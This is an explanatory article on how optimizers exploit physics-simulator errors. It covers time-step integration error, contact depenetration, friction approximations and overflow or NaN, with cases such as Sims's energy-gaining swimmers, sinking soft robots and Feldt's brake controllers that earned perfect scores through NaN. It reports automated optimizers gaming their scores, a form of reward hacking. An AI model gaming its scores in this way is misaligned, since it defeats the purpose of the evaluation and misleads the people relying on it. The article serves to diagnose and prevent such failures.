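# How optimizers exploit numerical errors in physics simulators

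## How a physics simulator computes motion, and where its errors come from

A physics simulator, or physics engine, is a program that computes how simulated bodies move and touch. Game studios use engines to make falling crates look right. Roboticists use them to test controllers without risking damage to a real machine, and to train control programs over far more attempts than a real robot could withstand. Much of this work pairs the engine with an optimizer, which is any procedure that searches for candidates with a high score. One example is an evolutionary algorithm, which copies the best designs so far with small random changes and tests the copies. Another is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a control program by trial and error. Other optimizers use the slope of the score to find changes that raise it.

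A physics engine computes motion in small time steps and with numbers of finite precision, so its results sometimes differ from real motion. Optimizers have repeatedly found exploits, which are candidates whose high scores depend on these computing errors or on bugs in the simulator. A single update of the engine shows how an exploit can arise.

### One update of the engine

A physics engine stores its world as a list of positions and velocities, which it updates in short intervals called time steps. In robotics, a time step lasts a few milliseconds. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives time steps of 4 ms for RoboTwin and 2 ms for LIBERO, two collections of simulated robot tasks. NVIDIA, which makes the PhysX engine, recommends at least 50 steps per second for complex scenes, so each step should last at most 20 ms.

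Consider a ball that falls onto a table. The engine first adds up the forces on the ball, here only gravity, and divides by its mass to get an acceleration. (For a robot the mass becomes a matrix, because a torque at one joint also moves the neighboring links.) The integrator, the rule that turns forces into new velocities and positions, then updates the velocity:

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × time step

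Next comes collision detection. A geometry routine measures the distance between nearby shapes and reports the pairs that touch or overlap. For each pair, the contact solver computes the forces between the two bodies: a push that keeps them from moving further into each other, and friction along the surface. The solver corrects the velocities to match, and only then does the engine move the ball:

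new position = old position + corrected velocity × time step

The simulator then advances the clock and repeats the cycle. The *Numerical Methods Primer* in the manual for DART, an open-source robotics engine, gives the steps in this order. Other engines order them slightly differently. MuJoCo, also written for robotics, includes the contact forces when it computes the acceleration, and its integrator then advances the whole state.

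Contact is the hard part of computing motion. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) starts from three laws. Under the Signorini condition, a contact can push but never pull, and it exerts no force on a body that is moving away. Under Coulomb's law, friction cannot exceed the pressing force times a friction coefficient. Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction on a sliding body points straight against the motion and so removes as much energy as it can. The laws are hard to solve together because the force at a contact depends on whether that contact sticks, slides or separates, which in turn depends on the forces at all the contacts. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) classes the full problem as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time, so engines approximate the solution.

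### Where error enters

The simplest source of error is the time step. A ball in free fall drops 4.905 m in the first second. With a 10 ms step, the two update rules above give 4.954 m, about 5 cm too far, because each step moves the ball at the speed it reaches only at the end of that step. A 5 ms step halves the error. The refinement test therefore reruns the simulation with a smaller time step (or a finer mesh, if it uses one) to see whether the score changes.

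The engine can also miss collisions, because it checks for them only at discrete moments. An object moving at 10 m/s covers 4 cm in a 4 ms step. If a wall is 1 cm thick, the object can be in front of it at one check and behind it at the next, so the engine never registers a hit. Engineers call this tunnelling. PhysX offers continuous collision detection to address this, but according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, the user has to enable it for the scene, for the pair of shapes and for each body.

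More often the engine detects the collision late, when the two bodies already overlap. Le Lidec and colleagues regard some overlap as unavoidable in engines of this type without corrections that take too much computation for robotics. The engine then pushes the bodies apart, a correction called depenetration that corresponds to no real force. The speed of the push is roughly the overlap divided by the time the engine takes to remove it, so removing a 20 mm overlap in one 4 ms step sends an object off at 5 m/s.

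How forcefully the correction separates overlapping objects depends on the engine and its settings. PhysX removes an overlap within one time step, up to a speed limit that the user can set, while MuJoCo spreads the removal over several steps. Zhou and colleagues placed a simulated can in a basket, with no robot present, at 300 positions near one where PhysX had falsely reported a deep overlap with the basket wall. The can shot away in 91% of positions under the benchmark's PhysX settings and 5% under MuJoCo's defaults. Setting the PhysX speed limit to 0.1 m/s reduced its rate to zero, while shortening MuJoCo's correction time from the default 20 ms to 8 ms raised its rate to 42%.

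Friction introduces a different kind of error. Coulomb's law confines the contact force to a cone around the contact normal. Many engines replace the cone with a four-sided pyramid to simplify computation, and some keep the cone but relax another law. Le Lidec and colleagues reimplemented the main variants in a shared codebase and used each to simulate a cube sliding across a plane.

| Approximation | Engines | What it gives up | Effect on a sliding cube |
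|---|---|---|---|
| Friction pyramid | Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | Equal friction in all directions | Veers off its straight path |
| Relaxed cone | MuJoCo, Drake | No push without touching | Hovers or bounces slightly |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Friction straight against the motion | Loses too little energy |

In the basic form of the relaxed cone, the cube hovers at a height equal to the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a 10 ms step, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, that is 5 mm. Le Lidec and colleagues note that smaller steps shrink this gap and that roboticists still dispute whether it matters. But Kurtz and Castro say that in MuJoCo and in one of Drake's formulations, the gap also depends on a damping parameter and does not vanish as the step shrinks. If they are right, a test that only shrinks the time step would miss this error.

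After choosing an approximation, the engine still has to solve it, usually by improving a guess repeatedly and stopping after a set number of iterations. When Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, the solvers that work through contacts one at a time ran out of iterations and produced unrealistic motion. There may also be more than one correct solution. A four-legged table at rest on a flat floor can divide its weight among its legs in infinitely many ways without moving. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, 2026) discusses the solver's role in selecting one of these solutions. The choice is harmless if the score depends only on motion, but a score that counts contact forces would depend partly on which solution the solver selected.

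The last source of error is the limited precision and range of stored numbers. A standard 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so 1 km from the origin of the simulated world, positions can only be stored in steps of about 0.06 mm. A result beyond the format's largest value causes an overflow, in which the stored number is wrong or infinite. Precision can matter well before such extremes. Shao, Dahmen and Roßmann (2025), in *Comparison and Evaluation of Different Simulation Environments for Rigid Body Systems*, used four engineering tools to model a forestry crane whose 27 joints form nine closed loops. In OpenModelica and Simscape, small errors in the starting positions added up around each loop until its ends no longer met and the solver failed. Those two tools needed starting positions accurate to a micrometer, while a millimeter was enough in Adams and VEROSIM.

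### What an optimizer does with a score

Most of these errors are small, and an engineer who simulates a handful of sensible designs may never notice them. An optimizer changes the odds. Write the computed score of a candidate as

computed score = real score + simulator error

The optimizer receives only each candidate's total score and selects the candidate with the higher total. It therefore cannot distinguish ten points gained through a better gait from ten points gained through a contact error.

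Larger searches find more of these errors. If one candidate in 100,000 triggers a large error in its own favor, someone who tries twenty designs will almost certainly miss it, but a search through ten million will find about a hundred such candidates. Le Lidec and colleagues write that training a robot controller can take up to billions of calls to the simulator. The search also builds on the errors it finds. In an evolutionary algorithm, high scorers leave more offspring, so a twitch that gains a little from an integration error in one generation becomes the starting point for one that gains more in the next.

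These errors don't make exploits inevitable. The winner can be a solution that doesn't depend on them if the errors are small compared with the real differences between candidates, or if good solutions that don't exploit errors are much easier to reach. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known collection of failures. It contains 32 anecdotes, mostly first-hand, selected from more than 90 submissions after a call for surprising results. The collection is good evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of simulator, but very weak evidence of how often they occur, because researchers weren't asked for runs that went as planned.

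### Artifact, simplification or wrong score

People often file all strange simulation results under "the optimizer cheated". Three different things can have happened, and they call for different repairs.

A numerical artifact is behavior that comes from how the engine computes the equations rather than from the equations themselves, so better computation removes it. Examples include the sudden launch of an overlapping can and the energy that some evolved swimming creatures gained from errors in a simple Euler integrator.

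A modeling simplification leaves something real out of the equations, so the simulated motion can be wrong even if the engine solves them perfectly. The versions of the game engines PhysX and Havok that researchers compared in 2015 omitted Coriolis forces, which act on moving parts of a rotating system. Reducing the time step would not have corrected this. Lehman and colleagues describe a purer case, in which William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring them with the physicists' own well-tested energy model. The search returned an arrangement with all the atoms at a single point, which the model did not rule out. The physicists patched the model, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

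The third possibility is a badly chosen score, which can be exploited even when the physics is entirely right. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with bodies and control networks evolving together. To get them to walk, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to carry the motion further. A real tower would also gain speed as it toppled, and the measuring period was short enough for a fall to score well. Sims fixed the problem without changing the physics, by giving each creature time to fall before he started measuring.

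Repairing a score can take several attempts. Peter Krcah, working with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jump, so he scored each one by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures raised that block nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumps. They were long poles with heavy heads that kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air.

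A refinement test helps distinguish the three. If a smaller time step destroys the result, the cause was probably numerical. If the result survives, either of the other explanations remains possible, and only a comparison with reality can expose an omission in the equations. The test is imperfect because the boundary between artifact and simplification is blurred. For example, the friction pyramid exists only to make computation easier, so it counts as an artifact, but a smaller time step does not bring it closer to a cone. Adding facets does, but it takes more computing time.

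### How far engines disagree

If each engine makes its own errors, the same scene should play out differently in different engines. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX on four test systems. They disclose that they are the developers of MuJoCo.

| Test system | Fastest engine (updates per second) | Slowest engine (updates per second) |
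|---|---|---|
| Robot arm and hand grasping a capsule | MuJoCo (6,500) | Bullet (2,900) |
| Humanoid falling and wriggling on the floor | MuJoCo (14,500) | PhysX (3,800) |
| Chain of five links swinging without contact | MuJoCo (243,200) | PhysX (6,400) |
| 27 loose capsules dropping onto the floor | ODE (23,700) | MuJoCo (3,600) |

The accuracy test measured each engine's self-consistency. It used a run with a step of 1/64 ms as the engine's own reference, then measured how far the engine deviated from that reference as the step grew to 32 ms. MuJoCo deviated least by orders of magnitude, even on the capsules, where it was slowest. PhysX and Havok deviated most. No engine did best on every conservation test. MuJoCo with a higher-order integrator conserved energy best, ODE conserved the angular momentum of a floating humanoid very well, and the engines that track every body separately conserved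 linear momentum better than MuJoCo.

Self-consistency compares an engine with itself, so an engine could score perfectly and still simulate the world inaccurately. The grasping test is more informative. The researchers looked for the largest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand. It was 16 ms in MuJoCo, 2 ms in PhysX, 1/4 ms in ODE and 1/32 ms in Bullet, a range of about 500 to 1. (They had no working controller for Havok.) All four engines held the capsule when the step was small enough, so the differences at larger steps came from numerical error, not from the engines' physical models. Part of the range may come from the setup. MuJoCo ran with its own stable damping, but for Bullet the researchers wrote a cruder version for uniformity, and they concede that Bullet's own method would probably have been more stable.

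Later work found that such differences can make a controller optimized in one engine score much worse in another. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained controllers in one engine and tested them in another, with 100 random seeds for each combination. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 200, controllers trained by one algorithm in Bullet averaged 182 there and 2.4 in MuJoCo. When the same algorithm trained controllers in MuJoCo, they averaged 199 there and 112 in Bullet. These results are a strong reason for caution about scores from a single engine, although the researchers used existing versions of each task, so some of the loss may come from differences in how programmers had set up the pole.

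Simulators can agree well when no contact is involved. In the forestry crane of Shao and colleagues, the forces at the most heavily studied joint were largely the same in all four tools. The crane tested only joints and smooth motion, because OpenModelica has no built-in contact or friction. With contact, results still differ between engines. Kurtz and Castro dropped a model of Spot, a four-legged robot, onto the ground with a 1 ms step. It sank up to 3.1 cm into the floor in MuJoCo and 6.4 mm in their own engine, CENIC. Both simulations looked plausible, and the two engines have different default stiffness, so these depths do not measure numerical error alone. Accuracy can also vary within one engine. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) reports that MuJoCo placed objects accurately across seven tests but made large rotation errors in two tests with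 a mesh model of a bunny, where unstable contact forces built up over time.

Since 2015, Bullet has come to work by default in joint coordinates, which gave MuJoCo much of its advantage on robots. Developers have also moved the engines onto graphics processors to run many simulations in parallel; *ComFree-Sim* (2026) lists two such versions of MuJoCo, as well as Isaac Gym, which runs on PhysX. Methods for choosing the time step have improved too. Engineering tools such as Adams have long used error control, in which the integrator makes two estimates of each step, uses their difference as the error estimate, and retries with a shorter step if the error is too large. Stiff contacts used to make this far too slow for robotics. On a simulated task with a robot, thin-walled bin and wire dish rack, Kurtz and Castro had to cut a fixed step to 1 ms to remove the visible artifacts, which slowed the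 simulation to a fifth of real-time speed. With error control, it ran without visible artifacts at more than three times real-time speed.

Reporting of these errors has improved less. Overlap is among the easiest to measure, yet *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of simulated robot hands, found it reported for only two engines, both from papers about contact accuracy. The field has also converged on fewer independent programs. According to *Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025), the newer simulators Genesis and Newton have adopted a graphics-processor version of MuJoCo as their core. The paper, which presents a simulator also built on MuJoCo, cites this as proof of the engine's quality. Because of the shared core, a design that passes in both MuJoCo and Newton has been tested twice on much the same contact model.

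## Evolved creatures that gained energy from integration and collision errors

In 1994, some of Karl Sims's virtual creatures scored well by growing tall and falling over. His creatures also exploited errors in the simulated physics. Swimmers gained speed from integration errors, and jumpers gained height from errors in the collision code. Sims later co-wrote an account of both, and his published description of the simulator is detailed enough to work out why the integration errors made the swimmers faster.

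### Sims's system

A creature's genes formed a graph. Each node held the dimensions of a rectangular block and the type and limits of its joint, and each link attached one block to another. A node could link back to itself, which produced chains of repeated segments. The nodes also held the creature's control network, which took in joint angles, contacts and light, passed these signals through simple functions, and applied the results to the joints as muscle forces. Sims capped each muscle's force in proportion to the larger cross-section of the two blocks it joined.

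*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a short video with a page of notes, shows creatures from many separate runs. Offspring could combine the genes of two parents. A typical run had a population of 300 and lasted 50 to 100 generations, with the best fifth surviving each generation. A run of 100 generations would produce about 24,000 creatures.

For swimming, Sims turned off gravity and added drag, which opposed the motion of each exposed surface in proportion to its area and the speed at which it pushed into the water. The water did not move. He scored creatures on their swimming speed, giving extra weight to the final part of the test so that a single push at the start would not win. For walking, he restored gravity and added a floor with friction. He scored jumpers by the height their lowest part reached.

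### Why twitching paid

Lehman, Sims and colleagues report that the simulator first used "a simple Euler method" as its integrator. It worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate when parts moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims calls such an error an energy leak, meaning that the body gains or loses energy that no force accounts for.

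The account does not specify which Euler method he used. The plainest one, forward Euler, has a defect that fits the story closely. It computes both updates from the values at the start of the step:

new position = old position + old velocity × time step

new velocity = old velocity + old acceleration × time step

Consider a body part that swings back and forth as if on a spring. For Sims's creatures this is close to literal, because a joint that bent past its limit met a restoring spring force. Let x be the displacement of the part, v its velocity, h the time step and ω the angular frequency, so that a full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. The acceleration is −ω²x, and the energy per unit of mass is

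E = ½v² + ½ω²x²

A forward Euler step replaces x with x + hv and v with v − hω²x. The new energy is therefore

E′ = ½(v − hω²x)² + ½ω²(x + hv)²

When the squares are multiplied out, the two terms that contain xv cancel, and what remains is

E′ = E × (1 + (hω)²)

A real swing without friction keeps its energy. The computed swing gains energy at every step, wherever the part is and however fast it moves, and the gain compounds. With an illustrative time step of 10 ms, 100 steps cover one second:

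| Angular frequency ω (radians per second) | Swings per second | Gain per step | Energy after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.01% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 30 | 4.8 | 9% | 5,500 |

A slow paddling stroke gains almost no energy, while a part that twitches about five times a second has thousands of times its original energy after one second. Rerunning the simulation with a smaller time step would expose this false energy gain. For the fastest swing in the table, a 5 ms step cuts the energy growth over one second from 5,500-fold to about 86-fold, and a 1 ms step cuts it to about 2.5-fold.

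Drag does not close the leak, but it sets a threshold. Sims's drag was proportional to speed, so it slows the part at a rate γv for some constant γ. On average, each step then multiplies the energy by

1 − γh + (hω)²

The energy grows only if hω² is larger than γ. With a step of h = 10 ms and γ = 1 per second, the threshold is ω = 10 radians per second. Slower swings die away, as they should in water, but faster ones grow. This would explain why the integrator seemed sound until something moved fast.

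It also helps to explain why the twitching parts were small. A block's resistance to turning about its end grows with the fifth power of its size, so if the spring at the joint stays the same, halving every dimension makes the block swing 5.7 times as fast. The cap on muscle strength also favored small parts, because it depended on the larger of the two connected blocks, so a small block on a large body could have a muscle sized for the large one. Twitching needed very little evolution, since Sims had included oscillators among the control network's functions and connecting one to a single joint was enough.

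Lehman and colleagues do not describe how a violent twitch became forward motion, but the creature probably paddled. In Sims's water, a surface meets much more drag when it moves broadside than when it moves edge-on, so a part that alternates between the two pushes the body along. The scoring may also have helped. If the early version already gave extra weight to the end of the test, it favored a creature whose energy was still compounding then.

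An engine can fix this with little computation by updating the velocity first and then moving the body with the new value, as DART does. The energy of the swing then fluctuates but stays bounded as long as hω is below 2. Sims's published simulator used Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, which takes more computation because it evaluates the forces at several points within each step. It also uses error control to set the step's length. Sims typically needed one to five steps per frame of 1/30 second, so his steps lasted about 7 to 33 ms. At 30 radians per second and a fixed 10 ms step, the classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, a close relative, loses about 0.1% of the energy over 100 steps, while forward Euler multiplies it by 5,500. Error control adds further protection by shortening the steps when a creature twitches faster.

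### Creatures that hit themselves

The jumpers exploited the collision code. According to Lehman and colleagues, a creature that knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way triggered an error that threw it into the air. The forces between two parts of the same body are equal and opposite, so they cannot move its center of mass on their own, which means the simulator was creating momentum. The error may have been a numerical artifact or a programming mistake, but Lehman and colleagues don't establish which.

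In a more colorful version of this story circulating elsewhere, the creatures grew paddles and traveled by hitting themselves with them, exploiting a fault in how the simulator conserved momentum. The first-hand account supports the self-hitting but not the paddles, and its creatures hit themselves to jump, not to travel. Sims's two technical papers from 1994 describe neither behavior. Sims links to a video of "Virtual Creature Bloopers" that shows unexpected methods of cheating, so the paddles may come from footage.

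The published simulator had several defenses against contact errors. If a step produced an overlap deeper than a set tolerance, the simulator went back and took a shorter step. Before each test, the simulator ran briefly to push apart any blocks that started out overlapping, and a creature whose blocks still overlapped scored zero. Sims did not record which defenses he added in response to an exploit and which he had planned from the start.

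He warned in print that energy leaks and even round-off errors "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He added that this can be an amusing way to debug a simulator but not necessarily a practical one. His documented cases don't include round-off, which is a much smaller error than the forward Euler leak in the table. That leak is 9% per step, whereas a 32-bit number is accurate to about one part in ten million.

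### Soft robots that sank into the floor

Nearly twenty years later, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) encountered a contact exploit that is easier to analyze. In *Unshackling Evolution*, they evolved soft robots made of small cubes called voxels, by default on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Each position could be empty or hold a soft filler, a stiff filler or one of two kinds of muscle, one swelling while the other shrank. The genes encoded a network that chose each voxel's material from its coordinates, which tended to produce large patches of the same material. A robot's score was the distance its center of mass moved during ten muscle cycles. Each experiment had 35 runs, each evolving 30 robots for 1,000 generations, for a total of about a million tests.

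The paper describes robots that gallop, inch along and jump, but does not mention an exploit. The account of the exploit comes from Lehman and colleagues, who include Nick Cheney. The exploit depended on how the simulator, VoxCAD, chose its time step. Its developers, Jonathan Hiller and Hod Lipson, write in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012) that each update advances the simulation by the "maximum stable timestep", to avoid wasting computation on shorter steps. VoxCAD estimated that robots with more voxels would be less stable and used shorter steps for them, so a robot's body determined how accurately it was simulated.

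Evolution produced robots with only a few voxels, which the simulator ran with a long time step. The bottom voxels of such a robot could sink into the ground between steps without the engine detecting a collision. The engine then pushed them back up, which added energy that did not come from the muscles. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

A simple model shows how much energy is available. Suppose that the floor acts as a spring, pushing up with a force of k times the overlap, and that a body of mass m arrives at speed v. In reality the floor slows the body from the moment of contact, and the spring stores exactly the energy that the motion loses. In the simulation, a body that is just above the floor at one check can be as much as vh below it at the next, without having met any resistance. It still has its full kinetic energy of ½mv². It now also has spring energy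 of

½k(vh)² = (kh²/m) × ½mv²

A single undetected step can thus add as much as kh²/m times the body's kinetic energy. For a 10 g body on a floor with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the maximum is 10% with a 1 ms step and 160% with a 4 ms step. This expression equals (hω)², as in the swimmers' case, because the body would bob on the floor's spring at an angular frequency ω = √(k/m).

How much of this energy the body keeps depends on how the engine computes the rest of the bounce. If the engine updates velocity before position, the errors on the way in and on the way out roughly cancel over many randomly timed landings. But the body can still keep up to about a quarter of the maximum from a well-timed bounce, and an optimizer can exploit this with a repeating gait that lands at the right moment each time.

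Small bodies were so effective because removing voxels lengthened the time step and reduced the mass, and both changes increase kh²/m. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers' repair was to increase the damping of voxels in contact with the ground, which removes some of the added energy. They also changed the calculation of the time step to reduce sinking, and raised the minimum size of a robot. Damping alone might not have been enough, since Hiller and Lipson warn that a collision damping ratio above 1 may make the simulation unstable.

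Some of the published experiments still rewarded small bodies. In one, the score fell in proportion to the share of the grid that the robot filled, so a robot with 400 of the 1,000 voxels kept 60% of its score. A gait that Cheney and colleagues call the Jitter, in which the robot bounces its rear section to push itself forward, evolved only in experiments with a penalty on the body. The Jitter may be physically sound, and the robots that used it had long bodies, unlike the tiny ones in the exploit. Cheney and colleagues archived every evolved robot with the source code and settings, so anyone who doubts the gait could rerun it with a smaller time step.

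In *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, a supervisor describes a student's first experiment with a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm, which was used to evolve soft robots. The best score rose over the generations and then plateaued, as expected. The supervisor knew that the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed a robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation. The post does not identify the bug, but the case shows that progress on an exploit can produce the same score curve as progress on a real gait.

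### Rebuilding the system on ready-made engines

Sims wrote his own physics code and ran it on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer that few laboratories had. Once ordinary PCs were fast enough, other researchers rebuilt his system with existing physics engines. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey (2001) used a commercial engine from MathEngine, their employer at the time. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami (2006) used ODE, an open-source engine, to evolve creatures that walk and creatures that throw. In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon replaced Sims's large set of control functions with standard artificial neurons.

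| Rebuild | Time step | Limits on the creatures | Physics trouble reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Massey | 50 ms | At most 4 to 10 body parts; limited joint forces | Bodies blew apart |
| Chaumont and colleagues | Not stated | Each hinge turns about one axis; land only | None |
| Miconi and Channon | 10 ms | Capped motor force and joint speed | None |

Taylor and Massey used the longest time step, 50 ms, and had the most trouble. This step is at least one and a half times as long as Sims's usual steps and two and a half times NVIDIA's current upper limit for complex scenes. Although they tried to limit the joint forces, some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that step. The constraint solver, which keeps the joints together, failed to reach a solution. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions.

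The score rewarded movement, so such an explosion could have scored very well. Taylor and Massey therefore counted the warnings that the engine issued for each creature and stopped the test when the count passed a threshold. They also checked for extreme velocities and stopped any creature that had already exploded. A shorter time step would have made the simulation more stable, but a run already took four to eight hours on one PC. They found a later version of MathEngine's software much more stable. But from their experience with it and other engines, including Havok, they concluded that all had weaknesses in some situations and that evolution would "almost inevitably" encounter them.

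The researchers also had problems with the score, which better physics would not have solved. Some swimmers gave one push and then coasted. Others started out folded and unfolded during the test, which shifted the center of mass and so counted as travel. The researchers had to experiment with several ways of measuring distance.

Thomas Ray, who worked with the same version of MathEngine, treated the instability as a feature. He chose the parents of each generation by how appealing they looked. Some of the creatures he selected had body parts that flew apart and then returned to their proper places, and he rejected creatures whose parts did not return. His results suggest that offspring can inherit a numerical artifact much as they inherit a gait.

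The other two rebuilds are the best evidence against reading Sims's "inevitably" literally. Chaumont and colleagues evolved a range of walkers, and then catapults that threw a block by kicking it, batting it or turning a somersault before letting go. When the shape of the block could evolve too, it tended to become flat and square, and in a typical run the throws lengthened as it flattened. None of this obviously violates physics. But the researchers had also removed some of the opportunities to exploit errors. They restricted each hinge to one axis for stability, and they had no swimmers, the group in which Sims's integration exploit appeared, because ODE does not simulate fluids. Their software could switch between engines, so they could have checked the throws directly, but they report no such comparison.

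Miconi and Channon ran 15 evolutions with 500 creatures each, and all but one produced interesting movement. They considered their creatures and Sims's clearly better than those of Taylor and Massey, though they admitted that this judgment was partly subjective. Several of their settings would have made exploits harder to find. They capped joint speed at 4 radians per second, which rules out wide, fast swings, although a part could still tremble over a small angle. Their engine also corrected errors slowly. They list an error-reduction value of 0.015. In ODE, the parameter of the same name is the fraction of an overlap that the engine tries to remove in one step. At that setting, parts that overlap by 20 mm separate at only 3 cm/s.

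The lack of reported exploits is still weak evidence that none occurred. Some of Miconi and Channon's creatures are "bouncers", which oscillate one or more joints very quickly and use the momentum to jump forward, with one full cycle of movement per jump. Fast oscillation and regular landings are features of real hopping, but they are also the conditions under which integration and contact errors can add energy. A rerun with a smaller time step would help to show whether the jumps relied on such errors, but Miconi and Channon do not report one.

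## Numerical overflow in an aircraft brake simulation and in the HalfCheetah benchmark

An overflow can invalidate a score in a single calculation, whereas the errors that sped up Sims's swimmers were small and built up over many time steps. In the late 1990s, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control an aircraft brake, and some received near-perfect scores because the simulator mishandled numbers that were too large or undefined. In 2021, a simulated cheetah learned to cartwheel so fast that MuJoCo could no longer compute its motion.

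### The aircraft brake

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) wanted several programs that did the same job but failed on different inputs, so that a majority vote could mask the failure of any one of them. Hiring several teams to write the programs is expensive, so Feldt evolved them with genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are programs, here trees of arithmetic operations. The algorithm swaps branches between good programs and changes other branches at random.

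The programs controlled a system that stops aircraft on a runway. A landing aircraft hooks a cable attached to tape on two drums, and the system brakes the drums as the tape unrolls. After every 10 m of cable, the program sets the brake pressure for the next 10 m, using inputs such as the length of cable already out and the speed of the drum. The aircraft's mass, which is not an input, ranges from 4,000 to 25,000 kg, and its landing speed ranges from 30 to 100 m/s.

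A good program had to meet four requirements:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 335 m, with a target of 275 m |
| Force in the cable or tape | 360 kN |
| Deceleration of the pilot | 2.8 g |
| Force on the aircraft's hook | Depends on mass and speed |

The target distance comes from a later experiment with the same brake, which Feldt (1998) describes in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*.

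To score a program, the simulator ran 25 landings in time steps of 62.5 ms. The fastest aircraft travels more than 6 m in one step. The simulator added penalties for each violated requirement, so a perfect program had a total of zero. If an aircraft ran past the 335 m limit, the program received 80% of the maximum penalty for that requirement, plus up to another 20% depending on the aircraft's remaining speed. The speed-dependent part helped evolution by giving a program that almost stopped the aircraft a smaller penalty than one that never braked. In some runs, a program also received a small penalty for stopping the aircraft away from the target.

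Each large penalty applies only when the simulator detects a violation, so a program that makes the detection fail scores as well as one that brakes perfectly.

### Two accounts of the overflow

Feldt expected evolution to need many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, evolution produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs also solved the task in very different ways, which was suspicious for such a hard problem. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Some programs created an enormous force when the hook met the cable. The calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, which meant no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, and therefore a perfect score.

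In an earlier account, *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, Feldt (2002) reports instead that the programs returned "not a number" (NaN), a value that computers use for undefined results. When a program did this in a certain state of the simulation, the simulated brake reached its goal without expending any energy.

The two accounts may describe the same fault. The numbers below are illustrations and do not come from Feldt's simulator:

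| Number format | Calculation | Stored result | Does the computer find it above 50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit whole number, from 0 to 65,535 | 65,535 + 5 | 4 | No |
| 64-bit floating point, up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ | Infinity | Yes |
| 64-bit floating point | Infinity − infinity | NaN | No |

Feldt's programs used floating-point numbers, and his simulator ran in Java, where a floating-point number that overflows becomes infinity instead of wrapping around to a small value, as an integer can. An infinite force would still fail a check against the limit. But a later calculation could turn infinity into NaN ("not a number"), and "greater than" and "less than" are both false for NaN. If the simulator kept the largest force so far and replaced it only when a new force was greater, a NaN would never replace the initial value of zero, and the simulator would report a maximum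 force of zero. This would reconcile the two accounts, although neither describes the code in enough detail to confirm it.

A program could also produce NaN without any large force. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) lists addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as operations that every program could use. With these, evolution could easily find an expression as simple as (x − x)/(x − x), which gives 0/0, or NaN, unless the system guards against division by zero.

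On a real runway, the enormous force in the later account would be disastrous. Stopping a 10,000 kg aircraft that lands at 70 m/s over 275 m requires an average deceleration of 0.9 g and a force of 89 kN. Stopping it within 10 m would require 25 g and about 2,450 kN. Even if the two sides of the cable shared the load equally, each would carry more than three times the limit. The cable would probably snap or the hook tear off, and the aircraft would continue down the runway without a brake. The effect of a NaN command is harder to predict because no pressure corresponds to it. Depending on the hardware, the brake might release, lock or keep its last setting.

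### What the repaired simulator showed

The exploit scored so well that every program in the population soon used it. Feldt found the fault easily once he traced one of the simulated landings. He fixed it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. Other researchers in his department had already used the simulator, and someone had converted it from C to Java for this work. A person would be unlikely to write a controller that returns NaN on purpose, so ordinary use might never have revealed the problem.

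The published results were much worse than the early perfect scores. Feldt ran the evolution 80 times, each with 1,000 programs over 200 generations, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. The best of these failed on 392 landings, the average on about 1,300 and the worst on 3,609. Many failures on light, fast aircraft only slightly exceeded the 2.8 g limit, so the programs had learned a good deal about braking. Still, Feldt (2002) concludes in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. His initial expectation that the problem would be difficult was therefore a good reason to doubt the perfect scores.

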